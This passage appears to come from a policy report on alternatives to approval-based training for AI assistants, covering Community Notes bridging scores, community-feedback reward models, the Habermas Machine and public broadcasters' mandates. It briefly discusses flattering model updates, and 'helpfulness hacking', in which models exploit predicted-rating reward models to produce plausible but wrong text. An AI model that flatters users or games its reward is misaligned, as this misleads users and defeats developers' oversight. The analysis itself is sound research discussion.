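The timing problem does carry over to AI assistants. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update could show whether users liked the new model, but not whether they would be better off for it months later. Facebook and YouTube detected slow effects by keeping a random group of users on a different ranking for months or years. An AI company could do the same with a model trained without user ratings. The results on X suggest that such a test should include new users, since taking a flattering model away from long-term users may not undo the habits and beliefs they have formed.

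Such a test would need a lot of people. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. With a single survey at the end, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations is about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

which is roughly 6,300 for an effect of 0.05 and 17,400 for an effect of 0.03. Surveying people beforehand as well, as Stray and colleagues did, reduces the number. A large AI company could manage this easily, but most outside researchers could not.

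A better signal may also produce a feed that people like less, as Add News did. A company would drop Add News if it judged the ranking by users' experience, but keep it if it judged by polarization. Users could fairly object to keeping it, since nobody asked them whether they wanted to feel warmer towards the other party, and they didn't learn more about the news either. But this conflict isn't inevitable. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarization by almost as much with no significant loss in reported experience, and YouTube's viewers ended up watching more after the company demoted videos it considered trash.

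## How do bridging algorithms work, and can they supply a reward for assistants?

*Bridging* algorithms score content by approval from people who usually disagree, instead of by total approval. X, formerly Twitter, lets users write corrections to other people's posts through its Community Notes programme, and uses a bridging algorithm to pick the corrections that everyone sees. Community Notes has real ratings from hundreds of thousands of people, whereas the "Diverse Approval" feed in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge relied on a language model's estimates. Researchers have since proposed training language models on the Community Notes score.

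### How does X choose which notes to show?

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a note about it. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the programme's original title, give the formula that predicts how person $u$ will rate note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

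The general mean $\mu$ reflects how readily people call notes helpful. The rater term $i_u$ is higher for generous raters. The rater's position $f_u$ and the note's position $f_n$ lie on a single scale, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term $i_n$ is the helpfulness left over after accounting for generosity and shared viewpoint. Only this term counts as the note's score, and X shows the note if that score reaches 0.40.

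Nobody enters anyone's politics. The algorithm looks for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings, by minimising

$$\sum e_{un}^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2)$$

Here $e_{un}$ is the gap between a person's actual rating and the predicted one. People who disagree about one contested note tend to disagree about others, and the positions capture that pattern. The second and third parts penalize large values. The penalty on the note term, 0.15, is five times the penalty on positions, 0.03, so the fit attributes ratings to shared viewpoint where possible. In the 2022 version, the algorithm then dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written poor notes, and ran the fit again.

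*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the same formula and penalties for the code used in that study. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that a note's position must be within 0.5 of zero. According to Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), part of X's official documentation, X also runs several versions of the model on different regions and topics, and sets a higher threshold for notes that a surprising number of raters call incorrect. Community Notes holds every note back for at least 30 minutes to gather more ratings. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, says that X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

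### A worked example

Suppose the general mean is 0.3, every rater term is zero, and raters on the left have position −1 and those on the right +1. Note X gets an average of 1 from the left and 0 from the right, while note Y gets 0.7 from both. For note X, the formula requires

$$0.3 + i_X - f_X = 1, \qquad 0.3 + i_X + f_X = 0$$

which gives a note term of 0.2 and a position of −0.5. The same steps for note Y give 0.4 and 0. If 80% of the raters are on the left, the results are:

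| | From the left | From the right | Plain average | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note X | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Note Y | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The plain average favours X because the left has more raters. The note term favours Y, and would do so with any share of left-wing raters, as long as both sides took part.

The penalties in the real fit change these values. With 50 ratings, 40 of them from the left, and the mean and rater positions held fixed, the note terms fall to about 0.199 and 0.398, so Y would narrowly miss the threshold. The penalties matter much more when one side is absent. If ten left-wing raters all give a note a 1 and nobody on the right has rated it, we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the note is helpful or merely left-wing. Because the note term carries the heavier penalty, the fit assigns only 0.12 to it and 0.58 to the note's left-wing position.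 Unanimous praise from one side therefore isn't enough to get the note shown.

But bridging doesn't require equal approval. In this simplified example, the note term is the average of the two sides' ratings minus 0.3. A note rated 1 by the left and 0.5 by the right scores 0.45, which beats note Y even though the right likes it less.

### What has Community Notes achieved?

Wojcik and colleagues compared bridging with ordinary approval. In a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021, some people saw a misleading tweet alone and others saw it with a note. Notes that had won at least 84% of contributors' votes made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, no better than the average for all the notes tested. Notes chosen by bridging made them 41% less likely to agree. People also found the bridging notes more helpful than the alternatives, by about three percentage points among Democrats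 and ten among Republicans.

The 41% is probably too high, because the team used this survey to choose among several algorithms, and the one that scores best usually does so partly by luck. In a larger survey the following April, notes chosen by bridging reduced agreement by 26%. That is still a useful effect, but the fair comparison with simple voting is less certain than it seemed from the first survey.

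The published notes also seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Allen and colleagues that found 97% of the notes it examined on that subject entirely accurate. Contributors to Community Notes can usually follow a link to a source before rating, which may be why their approval tracks accuracy better than the reactions of people talking with a persuasive chatbot.

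Notes also slow the spread of posts. In Twitter's own randomised test, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. Miller and colleagues cite two later studies of whole posts. One found that reposts fell 46% after a note appeared, and the other found that spread fell 62% on average. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, while those attached after about 48 hours cut them by less than 10%.

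Most notes arrive late or never. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while half of a post's reposts typically happen within 6.25 hours. If the number of reposts still to come keeps halving every 6.25 hours, about 87% of reposts happen before the note appears.

Chuai and colleagues examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to mid-2024. X displayed only 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status and disappeared, so only 7% of all the notes were shown and stayed up. Many of the unpublished notes presumably should not have been shown, but Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts that had accurate notes never displayed them to users.

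Notes on health and political posts were especially likely to disappear. Once a note was displayed, people who usually agreed with its author rated it more favorably, and those who usually disagreed rated it less favorably. The initial consensus partly reflected who had rated the note before it became prominent. *The trust consensus paradox*, from ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, argues that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarizing subjects.

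Truong and colleagues ran X's algorithm on simulated ratings, where they knew which notes were truly helpful. With a realistic pattern of ratings, it withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes in every condition, even when every rater was honest. In a smaller simulation where every rater rated every note, it withheld only 1.3%. Much of the problem is probably that each real note gets so few ratings, though the two simulations also differed in other ways.

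### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

A computer that could predict the missing ratings could score a text before anyone had read it. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose training language models on such scores and call the method *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. The team includes staff from X's Community Notes.

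The first step is to train a reward model on past ratings. This model predicts how each of several types of user would rate an answer, whereas an ordinary reward model predicts a single score. The system then combines the predictions into an expected note term and uses that as the reward. In the worked example, correct predictions would give note X a reward of 0.2 and note Y a reward of 0.4, so training would make texts like Y more likely. This would require no new votes, and the number of left-wing users in the training data wouldn't change which note got the higher reward, provided the data included enough ratings from both sides for the model to predict them well.

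Li and colleagues wanted language models to write notes and people to decide which ones appeared. X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025, and a year later the number of notes shown per day had risen by 86%. The largest AI writer is X's own. It uses two models, including CN Grok, which was post-trained on Community Notes data.

This is the closest thing to a full-scale test of the proposal. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, write that the training "uses inputs about what people previously found helpful". That could mean the note term served as the reward, or something simpler, such as imitating notes that had earned the helpful label. The system also uses predicted ratings when it writes. It samples up to three drafts from each model and keeps the one that a small classifier scores highest. Another customised version of Grok then rejects the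 draft if it predicts that raters won't find it helpful. After submission, a further model checks the early ratings every minute and deletes notes that are likely to fail.

In June 2026 this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, but received only 22% of contributors' ratings. Of the ratings its notes received, 29% went to notes that X ended up showing, compared with 17% for the best human writers. Some of that advantage comes from deleting weak notes before they collect many ratings.

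So a system trained on bridging data can write notes that satisfy people who usually disagree. These figures cover the whole system, including the other model and all the filters, so they can't show how much CN Grok's training contributed. Success was also measured by the same approval the system was built to win, so the results are weak evidence of whether the notes were more accurate. The task is also much narrower than what people ask of an assistant, because a note is a short correction to one public post, with links.

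Other developers may find the experiment hard to repeat. X prohibits using its content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model, so they would probably have to collect their own ratings from people with different views.

### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a related system that Google DeepMind built for groups that want to agree on a statement. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that fair public discussion can produce legitimate agreement.

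Each member of a small group first writes down an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group. A reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the best ones. The members rank these and write criticisms, which the system uses to produce a revised statement.

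More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process.

The voting rule is designed to pick a statement that would beat each alternative head to head, so three members of a group of five could still outvote the other two. The round of criticism protects the minority, and Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements gave weight to dissenting opinions. An assistant trained on predicted ratings has no such round. Its answer goes to one user, and the people whose ratings the reward model predicted never see it.

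### Is agreement a guide to truth?

Bridging cancels opposite political biases, as averaging slant ratings from both parties does, but it leaves any error that the two sides share. Li and colleagues worry about this problem, which they call "helpfulness hacking". A model trained to win high ratings may learn to write notes that seem neutral and well-sourced but are wrong. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study hardly noticed inaccurate claims in conversation, and nothing suggests that combining both parties' impressions would have exposed them.

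Agreement can also fail as a reward when only one side is mistaken. Suppose a plain, correct answer about an election result gets 0.9 from one side and 0.2 from the other, while a vague answer that calls the result "disputed" gets 0.6 from both. With a mean of 0.3, the note term is 0.25 for the correct answer and 0.3 for the vague one. On X, a correction that fails to win over both sides doesn't appear, which leaves readers no worse informed. An assistant has to give some answer, so training on the note term would push it towards the vague one.

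A developer can reply that bridging doesn't have to do the fact-checking. If someone first removes the answers that contradict the official count, bridging can select from the rest, for instance by finding the wording that the loser's voters consider respectful. The accuracy of vaccine notes suggests that raters with sources can do some of the checking too, but that isn't enough for facts that one party has a strong reason to reject.

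Rewarding raters for agreeing with the outcome may make their agreement less informative. From September 2022, Community Notes contributors gained or lost standing depending on whether their ratings matched the final verdicts. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between shared viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

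Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as people guessing what the majority would say. Other changes could have contributed. Twitter got a new owner that October and, as R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* recounts, began showing notes on the main site in November. The correlation might also have fallen because people had become less partisan, which would be good news. Still, a developer who pays raters for matching the consensus gives them a reason to hide the disagreement that bridging depends on.

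An alternative is to give more weight to raters with better judgement, but researchers disagree about how to measure it. Alimohammadi and colleagues would give more weight to people whose ratings are predictable once the model has accounted for their viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, object that a committed partisan can be very predictable without paying attention to quality. They give more weight to people whose ratings, after removing the effect of ideology, track the model's estimate of quality. Their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current algorithm's accuracy on widely rated notes. However, it comes closer to rewarding agreement, because the model estimates quality from other raters' judgements.

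### Which disagreement should the algorithm bridge?

Community Notes models disagreement along one dimension. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but it only reduced the prediction error from 0.076 to 0.073. Goyal and colleagues add that a single dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and that extra dimensions may only fit noise when each person rates less than 1% of notes.

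That is a fair defence for corrections to American political posts, but ratings of an assistant could be different, because the algorithm fits whatever division among raters is largest. If users disagree most over whether answers should be long or short, it will favour answers of a length both sides can accept and will not account for political disagreement. On a question about rent control, the relevant division may be between tenants and landlords, and each group includes voters from both parties. A developer can fit separate models to separate topics, as X does, or decide in advance which groups to compare.

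Even with the right scale, a bridging algorithm can overlook a minority found on both sides. Suppose an assistant tells people that anyone can vote in person at their local polling station. On both the left and the right, nineteen in twenty raters give this a 1. The rest use wheelchairs, know that the local station has steps, and give it a 0. Both sides average 0.95, the note term is a very high 0.65, and the only raters who spotted the error have almost no effect on the result.

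Li and colleagues' method could help here, because a reward model that predicts ratings by type of user could include wheelchair users as a type. The developer might then require approval from every group, but each extra group makes approval harder to get. If each group has an 80% chance of approving a reasonable answer, independently of the others, all of them approve 64% of the time with two groups, 33% with five and 11% with ten. Someone also has to choose the groups, and a company that chooses them privately has considerable power over which answers count as acceptable.

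### Will bland answers win?

A model trained to avoid offending anyone may learn to write uninteresting text. Li and colleagues expect that simply maximising the note term would produce a single "optimally inoffensive" style, and suggest rewarding some notes for being new in style or approach as well as for their predicted score. However, rewarding novelty wouldn't ensure substance, because an assistant could find many new ways to avoid a question.

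Community Notes has some protection against empty notes, because its raters can mark a note down for missing the key points. An assistant's raters could do the same if the developer asked them whether the answer dealt with the question, as well as whether it was fair. Balanced answers also need not be empty, and people from both parties preferred neutral answers in Hall's study of political slant.

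Predicted ratings are also easier to game than real ones. Training favors whatever raises the reward model's score, as Meta's chatbot team found with its twelfth version. A reward model that predicts the ratings of six kinds of user can make errors about each, which training can exploit. These errors may well be similar, since the same network makes all the predictions. On X, real people rate each note before the public sees it, so a note with a mistakenly high predicted rating can still fail. A developer of assistants could copy part of this by regularly having real people from each group rate a sample of new answers and retraining the reward model on their ratings.

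Real raters can cheat too. Truong and colleagues found in simulation that the algorithm broke down completely when about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating. Goyal and colleagues point out that new accounts are a particular weakness, because the penalties place an unknown rater near the neutral centre, where a rating has the most influence on a note's estimated quality. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a real campaign, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a note about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had won helpful status within about three hours and lost it after about 24. An AI company could avoid most of these problems by recruiting its own panel and checking who the members are, instead of counting anyone's thumbs-up.

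### Why civic questions suit bridging and private medical ones don't

Bridging is most useful when raters' political biases are large and the errors they share are small. Both conditions often hold when raters judge descriptions of a political dispute. Supporters and opponents of a new immigration law will each overrate an answer that favours their own side, but each side knows its own arguments well enough to notice when the answer misstates them. The law also affects both sides, so an answer to one person can reasonably take account of what the others would think of it.

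When people rate answers to private medical questions, their errors mostly lean the same way, whatever their politics. Democrats and Republicans with a cold both hope for an antibiotic, and both like to hear that a headache is nothing serious. Because there is little political bias to cancel, averaging across parties gives almost the same result as a plain average. Dividing patients by age or temperament wouldn't help either, unless one group erred in the opposite direction. The right answer also depends on details of one person's body, which strangers shouldn't see and usually couldn't assess.

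Bridging can help an assistant fairly describe political disputes about health, such as whether a government should require vaccination, but it can't establish whether a particular painkiller is safe for a woman who takes blood thinners.

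## What do public broadcasters show about serving an audience by mandate?

Bridging changes whose approval counts, but its scores still come from people's ratings. Public broadcasters work under a *mandate*, a duty, set in law, charter or written policy, that defines good service independently of audience ratings. The BBC has had one since 1927, when it received its first royal charter.

### How does a mandate work?

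The UK government (2016) describes the Royal Charter as the BBC's constitutional basis. The Charter requires the BBC to act in the public interest and to serve all audiences with impartial, high-quality and distinctive services that inform, educate and entertain. It also lists five public purposes, starting with impartial news and information to help people understand the world and take part in it.

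The BBC's mandate is too broad to judge a single news bulletin by, so the regulator, Ofcom, adds detail. It sets licence conditions, such as minimum hours of news, and enforces a broadcasting code that requires "due" impartiality, meaning impartiality appropriate to the subject. A programme about a tax rise has to give proper weight to supporters and opponents, but a report on vaccines need not give half its time to someone who claims they contain microchips. A viewer who thinks the BBC has broken the code complains to the BBC first and can then go to Ofcom, which can rule against the BBC or fine it.

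The BBC still measures approval by asking a panel of viewers and listeners to mark programmes out of ten, and it tracks how many people it reaches and how many trust its news. But a high mark doesn't excuse a biased report. Reach matters because a channel can't inform people who don't watch it, however well it fulfils its duties. None of these figures measures whether viewers learn more, so the best evidence on that comes from researchers who have tested people's knowledge.

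Swedish law and broadcasting licences also require public broadcasters to be impartial and accurate, and a review board examines programmes after they air. Since 2019 Swedes have paid for these broadcasters through a fee based on income. British households that need a TV licence pay a flat fee, which rose to £180 a year in April 2026, according to the UK government's *Cost of TV licence fee set for 2026/27*.

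The British system is under review because the BBC's current Charter expires at the end of 2027. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's consultation paper *Britain's Story* (December 2025) reports that 94% of adults use the BBC in an average month. But fewer people are paying the licence fee, and the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) warns of "managed decline" if nothing changes. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Time for a "bold, confident and unapologetic" approach* (2026) adds that any new duties, for instance in media literacy, need matching money or an admission that the BBC will do less elsewhere.

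C21Media's *UK streaming customers reportedly face paying BBC licence fee under government plan* (2026) describes a reported plan to charge users of Netflix, Prime Video and Disney+ the licence fee whether or not they use the BBC. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the government hadn't decided, as Hibbs (2026) reports in *PM says TV licence fee must be "fair to everyone"*. A petition about the idea had already drawn 600,000 signatures. The fee means the BBC doesn't have to please every viewer every evening, but it lasts only as long as enough voters tolerate paying it.

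### Do people learn more from public television?

*News Use, Political Knowledge, and Misperceptions in 18 Countries* (Van Aelst, Gehle and colleagues, 2026) found that people who followed traditional news media, and the public broadcaster in particular, tended to know more about politics. People who got news from social media and messaging apps typically knew less and held more false beliefs. The paper also cites research showing that people learn less from social media even though they may feel they are learning, much like the physics students who preferred the polished lecture.

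*Does Public Service TV and the Intensity of the Political Information Environment Matter?* (Strömbäck, 2017) describes a 2009 study in which Curran and colleagues compared television in Finland, Denmark, Britain and the United States. The Finnish and Danish systems, which are closer to the public service model, carried more hard news, such as politics and world affairs, and people in those countries knew more about those subjects.

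Comparing viewers with non-viewers can overstate how much public news teaches, because informed people are more likely to choose it. Suppose half the people in a hypothetical country are interested in politics and can answer six questions out of ten, while the other half can answer four. If 80% of the interested people and 20% of the others watch the public channel, its viewers average 5.6 correct answers and everyone else averages 4.4. The channel would appear to add 1.2 correct answers even if it taught its viewers nothing.

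Researchers usually try to solve this by comparing people who report the same level of interest, but such reports are imprecise. If each person's report is right 80% of the time, then among people who call themselves interested, the truly interested make up

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 94\%$$

of the channel's viewers but only 50% of the non-viewers. The false effect is still $2 \times (0.94 - 0.50) \approx 0.88$ answers. Adjusting for reported interest has removed only about a quarter of it.

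In *Auntie Knows Best?*, Soroka, Andrew and colleagues (2012) tried to reduce the problem by matching. They used 2010 surveys from Canada, Italy, Japan, Norway, South Korea and Britain, each with 10 to 16 questions about people and events in the news. They estimated how likely each person was to watch public news at least five days a week, based on age, education, interest in news and use of other media. They then compared regular viewers with people who were about as likely to watch regularly but didn't, and did the same for commercial news.

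People who watched public news had a clear knowledge advantage in Norway and Britain, a smaller one in Canada and Japan, and almost none in Korea. In Italy, people who watched the public broadcaster's news knew less than similar people who didn't. The advantage was largest where broadcasters got most of their money from public funds and had strong legal independence from government. Italy's broadcaster was the least independent of the six. As Soroka and colleagues acknowledge, a pattern across six countries is only suggestive, since Norway and Britain differ from Italy in many other ways.

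Matching may not have removed all the selection from their results. BBC news viewers also did better on questions about sport and celebrities, and their advantage was larger than that of commercial news viewers. The BBC covers sport, so some of this could be learning. But we would also expect this result if people who choose the BBC know more about most things.

Strömbäck's own study controls better for what people already knew. He surveyed 2,281 Swedes four times in 2014, a year with both a European and a national election. In the last three surveys he asked six questions about events since the previous survey, so nobody could have known the answers at the start. He also adjusted for interest in politics, general political knowledge, and use of the other news programmes. The table gives the change in correct answers, out of six, for each step up a five-step viewing scale from "never" to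 "daily".

| News programme | After the European election | Summer | After the national election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport (public) | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Aktuellt (public) | +0.02, not significant | +0.05 | +0.02, not significant |
| TV4 Nyheterna (commercial) | −0.03, not significant | −0.04 | −0.05 |

A daily viewer of Rapport therefore answered about half a question more than someone who never watched it. Two programmes from the same broadcaster, under the same mandate, had quite different results, and Strömbäck could not explain why. The negative figures for TV4 are also suspicious, since watching a serious news programme is unlikely to make people know less about the news. Viewers may have watched TV4's news instead of something more informative, or the adjustment may still have missed differences between the audiences.

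Other studies find less evidence that public television informs people better. *Public Television, Private Television and Citizens' Political Knowledge* found that watching either public or private television news was associated with greater knowledge, but only among people with little interest in politics, and the public channels' average advantage wasn't significant. *Commercial Television and Voter Information* tracked Swedes before and after commercial television arrived. People who started watching its news gained more political knowledge than those who didn't, and it attracted people who had known little beforehand. They may have started watching because they were becoming more interested in politics, so selection could exaggerate the benefit of commercial news here, as it can for public news in other studies.

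Comparing viewers within a country may also miss part of a public broadcaster's effect. According to *Does public media enhance citizen knowledge*, a review of research, commercial channels show more prime-time news in countries with strong public television. If the BBC leads its rivals to show more news, people who never watch the BBC benefit too, which shrinks the measured gap between them and its viewers.

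### What happened when geography decided what people could watch?

*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) avoids the selection problem by using differences in TV reception caused by mountains and transmitter locations, which viewers don't choose according to their taste in programmes. It studies Mediaset, the commercial network that Silvio Berlusconi built in Italy in the early 1980s. Mediaset's channels carried light entertainment and no news programmes until 1991, while RAI, the public broadcaster, carried far more news and educational programmes. By 1987 Mediaset's audience was about as large as RAI's, so it was a great success by the standard of what viewers chose.

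In 1985 about half of Italians could get a good Mediaset signal, and by 1990 nearly everyone could. In a 2017 working paper, Durante and colleagues calculated how strong each town's signal would have been over flat ground, then compared towns in the same area whose actual signal was stronger or weaker than that because of the terrain. An early signal one standard deviation stronger raised the vote for Berlusconi's party in 1994 by about one percentage point, and some effect persisted for five elections.

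A vote for Berlusconi isn't evidence of harm, but lower test scores come closer to it. Among adults who had been under ten in 1985, the same difference in signal lowered numeracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation and literacy by about a fifth. It also made them 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics. People aged 10 to 38 in 1985 showed no significant loss on either test. The estimates for the youngest group are imprecise, and the literacy estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

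This is good evidence that a service can win a large audience while doing some of that audience lasting harm. The children who enjoyed the cartoons could not have reported the harm in a rating, and probably never learned of it as adults. It is weaker evidence for mandates, because it compares towns that had more years of commercial entertainment with towns that had fewer, and all of them already had RAI. It is also in tension with the finding by Soroka and colleagues that people who watched RAI's news tended to know less. Entertainment television may have harmed Italian children, and public television may still have done adults little good.

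In Canada, television run under a public mandate reduced voter turnout. *From Couch to Poll* (Bühler and Dickens, 2024) studies the 1950s, when a "one-station policy" gave each area either a public or a private television station, never both. Viewers couldn't choose between the two kinds of station, so their choices couldn't distort the comparison. According to *National Content, Local Consequences*, 190researchblog's summary of the version published in 2026, public television lowered turnout by 2.1 percentage points compared with districts that had no television, while turnout in districts with private stations stayed at its earlier level.

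Public and private stations showed similar amounts of entertainment, but private stations carried more than twice as much local information because it was cheap to make. The public broadcaster's purpose was to build a national culture, so its viewers gave up local newspapers and radio for national news and heard less about the candidates they could vote for. Turnout isn't the same as knowledge, however. It is also less certain that public television made sitting members of parliament harder to beat, since the 2026 version reports this effect but the 2024 version found none.

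Commercial television did similar damage in the United States. BI Norwegian Business School's *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour* (2017) describes Matthew Gentzkow's finding that Americans left newspapers and radio for commercial television and that turnout then fell sharply. The effect seems to depend on whether a new service carries the information that people give up to use it. A mandate can require this, but Canada's had a different goal. An AI company could make the same mistake if it replaced thumbs-up ratings with a well-meant duty. For example, it could reward an assistant for balanced accounts of national politics even though the assistant knows nothing about the local school board.

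### How do public broadcasters recommend programmes?

When a broadcaster puts the news between two popular shows, people who would never look for news see some anyway. Soroka and colleagues give this as one reason why public broadcasters with large audiences may teach viewers more. Online, each person chooses what to watch, and a recommender that predicts clicks will soon stop offering news to someone who skips it.

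Editors at Swedish Radio score each news item for its importance and for how long it should stay prominent, and note how well it reflects the broadcaster's values, such as reporting from the scene. Software uses these scores to order the items in the broadcaster's app and on its website, so the editors' judgement is part of the ranking, much like the quality scores that social media platforms use.

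Another method rewards variety directly. A standard formula fills a list one place at a time, choosing the programme with the highest value of

$$\lambda\, p_i - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in S} \text{sim}(i,j)$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the person will play programme $i$, $S$ is the set of programmes already on the list, and $\text{sim}$ measures how alike two programmes are, from 0 to 1. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much predicted interest counts relative to variety.

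Suppose the list already has one true-crime podcast. A second has a 30% chance of a play and a similarity of 0.9 to the first, while a documentary on housing has an 18% chance and a similarity of 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the podcast scores 0.18 and the documentary 0.15. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the scores are 0.06 and 0.12, so the documentary gets the place. The order switches at a $\lambda$ of about 0.87, and the broadcaster can't determine from click data, however much it has, which side of that number to choose. A quiz show just as unlike the podcast would also satisfy the formula, so a broadcaster that wants people to be better informed has to add a term for public value, such as the Swedish editors' scores.

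Broadcasters have published much more about how their recommender systems work than about whether audiences learn from them. The closest experiment is probably the "Add News" feed in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which didn't measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. A recommender can suggest a documentary without getting anyone to watch it, and may have less effect than the old broadcast schedule did.

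### Who may overrule people's own judgement?

People complained that John Reith, the BBC's first director-general, gave the public what he thought it needed. He replied in 1924 that "few know what they want, and very few what they need". Many people would find that attitude insufferable in a broadcaster, and worse in a company whose AI assistant answers their private questions.

The simplest objection is that adults are entitled to choose badly. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good isn't a sufficient reason to force them to do anything. His example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is only a possibility and he knows about it, he may decide for himself whether to cross.

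Mill's example supports giving a true answer to a user who approves of a false one about her pension. Like the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe, she is missing a fact, and she can still ignore it once she has it. The objection is much stronger against an assistant that refuses to write the reassuring letter she asked for, or lectures her about wanting it. People can still ask for whatever they like if an assistant isn't trained on their approval.

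Training on approval also overrides some people's choices. A model trained on everyone's ratings favours the majority, as with the unhappy endings that most readers preferred, so people who want frank criticism of their short stories may get praise instead. User autonomy is a good reason to let people tell an assistant how to treat them, but a poor reason to reward whatever pleases the most people.

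The objection that experts have their own biases is harder to answer. Editors, doctors and AI researchers differ from the public in education, income and often politics, and they may mistake their own tastes for quality. In Canada, officials who feared American culture decided what public television was for, and voters lost local news. Experts also make ordinary professional errors. In 2024 the BBC's *Panorama* joined two parts of a Donald Trump speech delivered almost an hour apart, which made him seem to call directly for violence. The edit became a scandal a year later, when a memo by a former adviser on editorial standards leaked, and the director-general resigned.

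That episode counts partly in favour of mandates. Few viewers could have spotted the join, so their ratings wouldn't have exposed it, whereas the adviser could show how the programme fell short of a published standard. But the problem became public only through a leak, which suggests that a written standard does little unless somebody outside the organisation is checking.

Governments can also capture a public broadcaster without changing its mandate. A government witness told a House of Commons committee that ministers had frozen the BBC's licence fee more often than not over about 15 years. A broadcaster that depends on ministers for its next funding settlement has a reason not to annoy them. Ken Newton, writing for *The Political Quarterly*, argues that politicians and commercial rivals both favour commercialising public media, politicians because they prefer news outlets that faithfully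 repeat their words, and rivals because they want a larger share of the market. The public has little formal say. The Media Reform Coalition complains in *A blueprint for permanent decline* that the government's consultation on the Charter reduces licence fee payers' views to a few percentages from a survey.

Finally, a service can inform people only if they keep using it. Suppose one news service teaches each user three facts a week and reaches 40% of the country, while a livelier one teaches two facts and reaches 70%. The first teaches 1.2 facts per inhabitant and the second 1.4, so the less informative service does more good. The licence fee protects the BBC's income for a while when viewers drift away, but an AI company has no such protection, and its users can switch to a more flattering rival in a minute. Any standard that ignores approval entirely is therefore likely to fail. A company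 needs enough approval to keep its users, but it doesn't have to maximise it.

### Can a company overrule approval without overruling the user?

Philosophers have tried to define what is good for people without letting someone else decide. On *informed-preference* theories, something is good for you if you would want it for yourself when fully informed and thinking clearly. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk because it reminds him of home. He is dehydrated, and milk will make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him by a standard that comes from Lonnie, not his doctor.

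This report's definition of user interest follows the same idea and has the same weakness. Nobody can ask the fully informed Lonnie what he would want. The guess is safe for dehydration, because almost anyone would want to feel better. It is much less safe for a woman deciding whether to leave a secure job to paint. In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati both argued that a single person may not be able to take in what each possible life would be like and compare them fairly. A company could then attribute its own preferences to an imaginary wiser user. The theory justifies correcting a factual mistake that the user would want corrected, but it gives a company very little authority to decide how people should live.

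Users can also set the standard themselves. If a man tells his assistant in January to be blunt about his novel, then gives blunt comments a thumbs-down in March, following the January instruction holds him to a standard he chose. He should be able to change it, but deliberately rather than through a few irritated clicks. Letting users set the standard protects their autonomy better than an expert panel could. In practice, though, most people on social media platforms never touched the ranking controls, and the company still has to pick a default for people who don't choose.

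Defaults are where published rules and outside checks matter most. If a company publishes its rules, people can object to them before they use the product, and critics can compare the rules with what the assistant actually does. Independent audits can then find faults that users would miss. Suppose auditors draw 1,000 answers at random and find that 40 break a published rule. The estimated rate is 4%, with a 95% margin of error of

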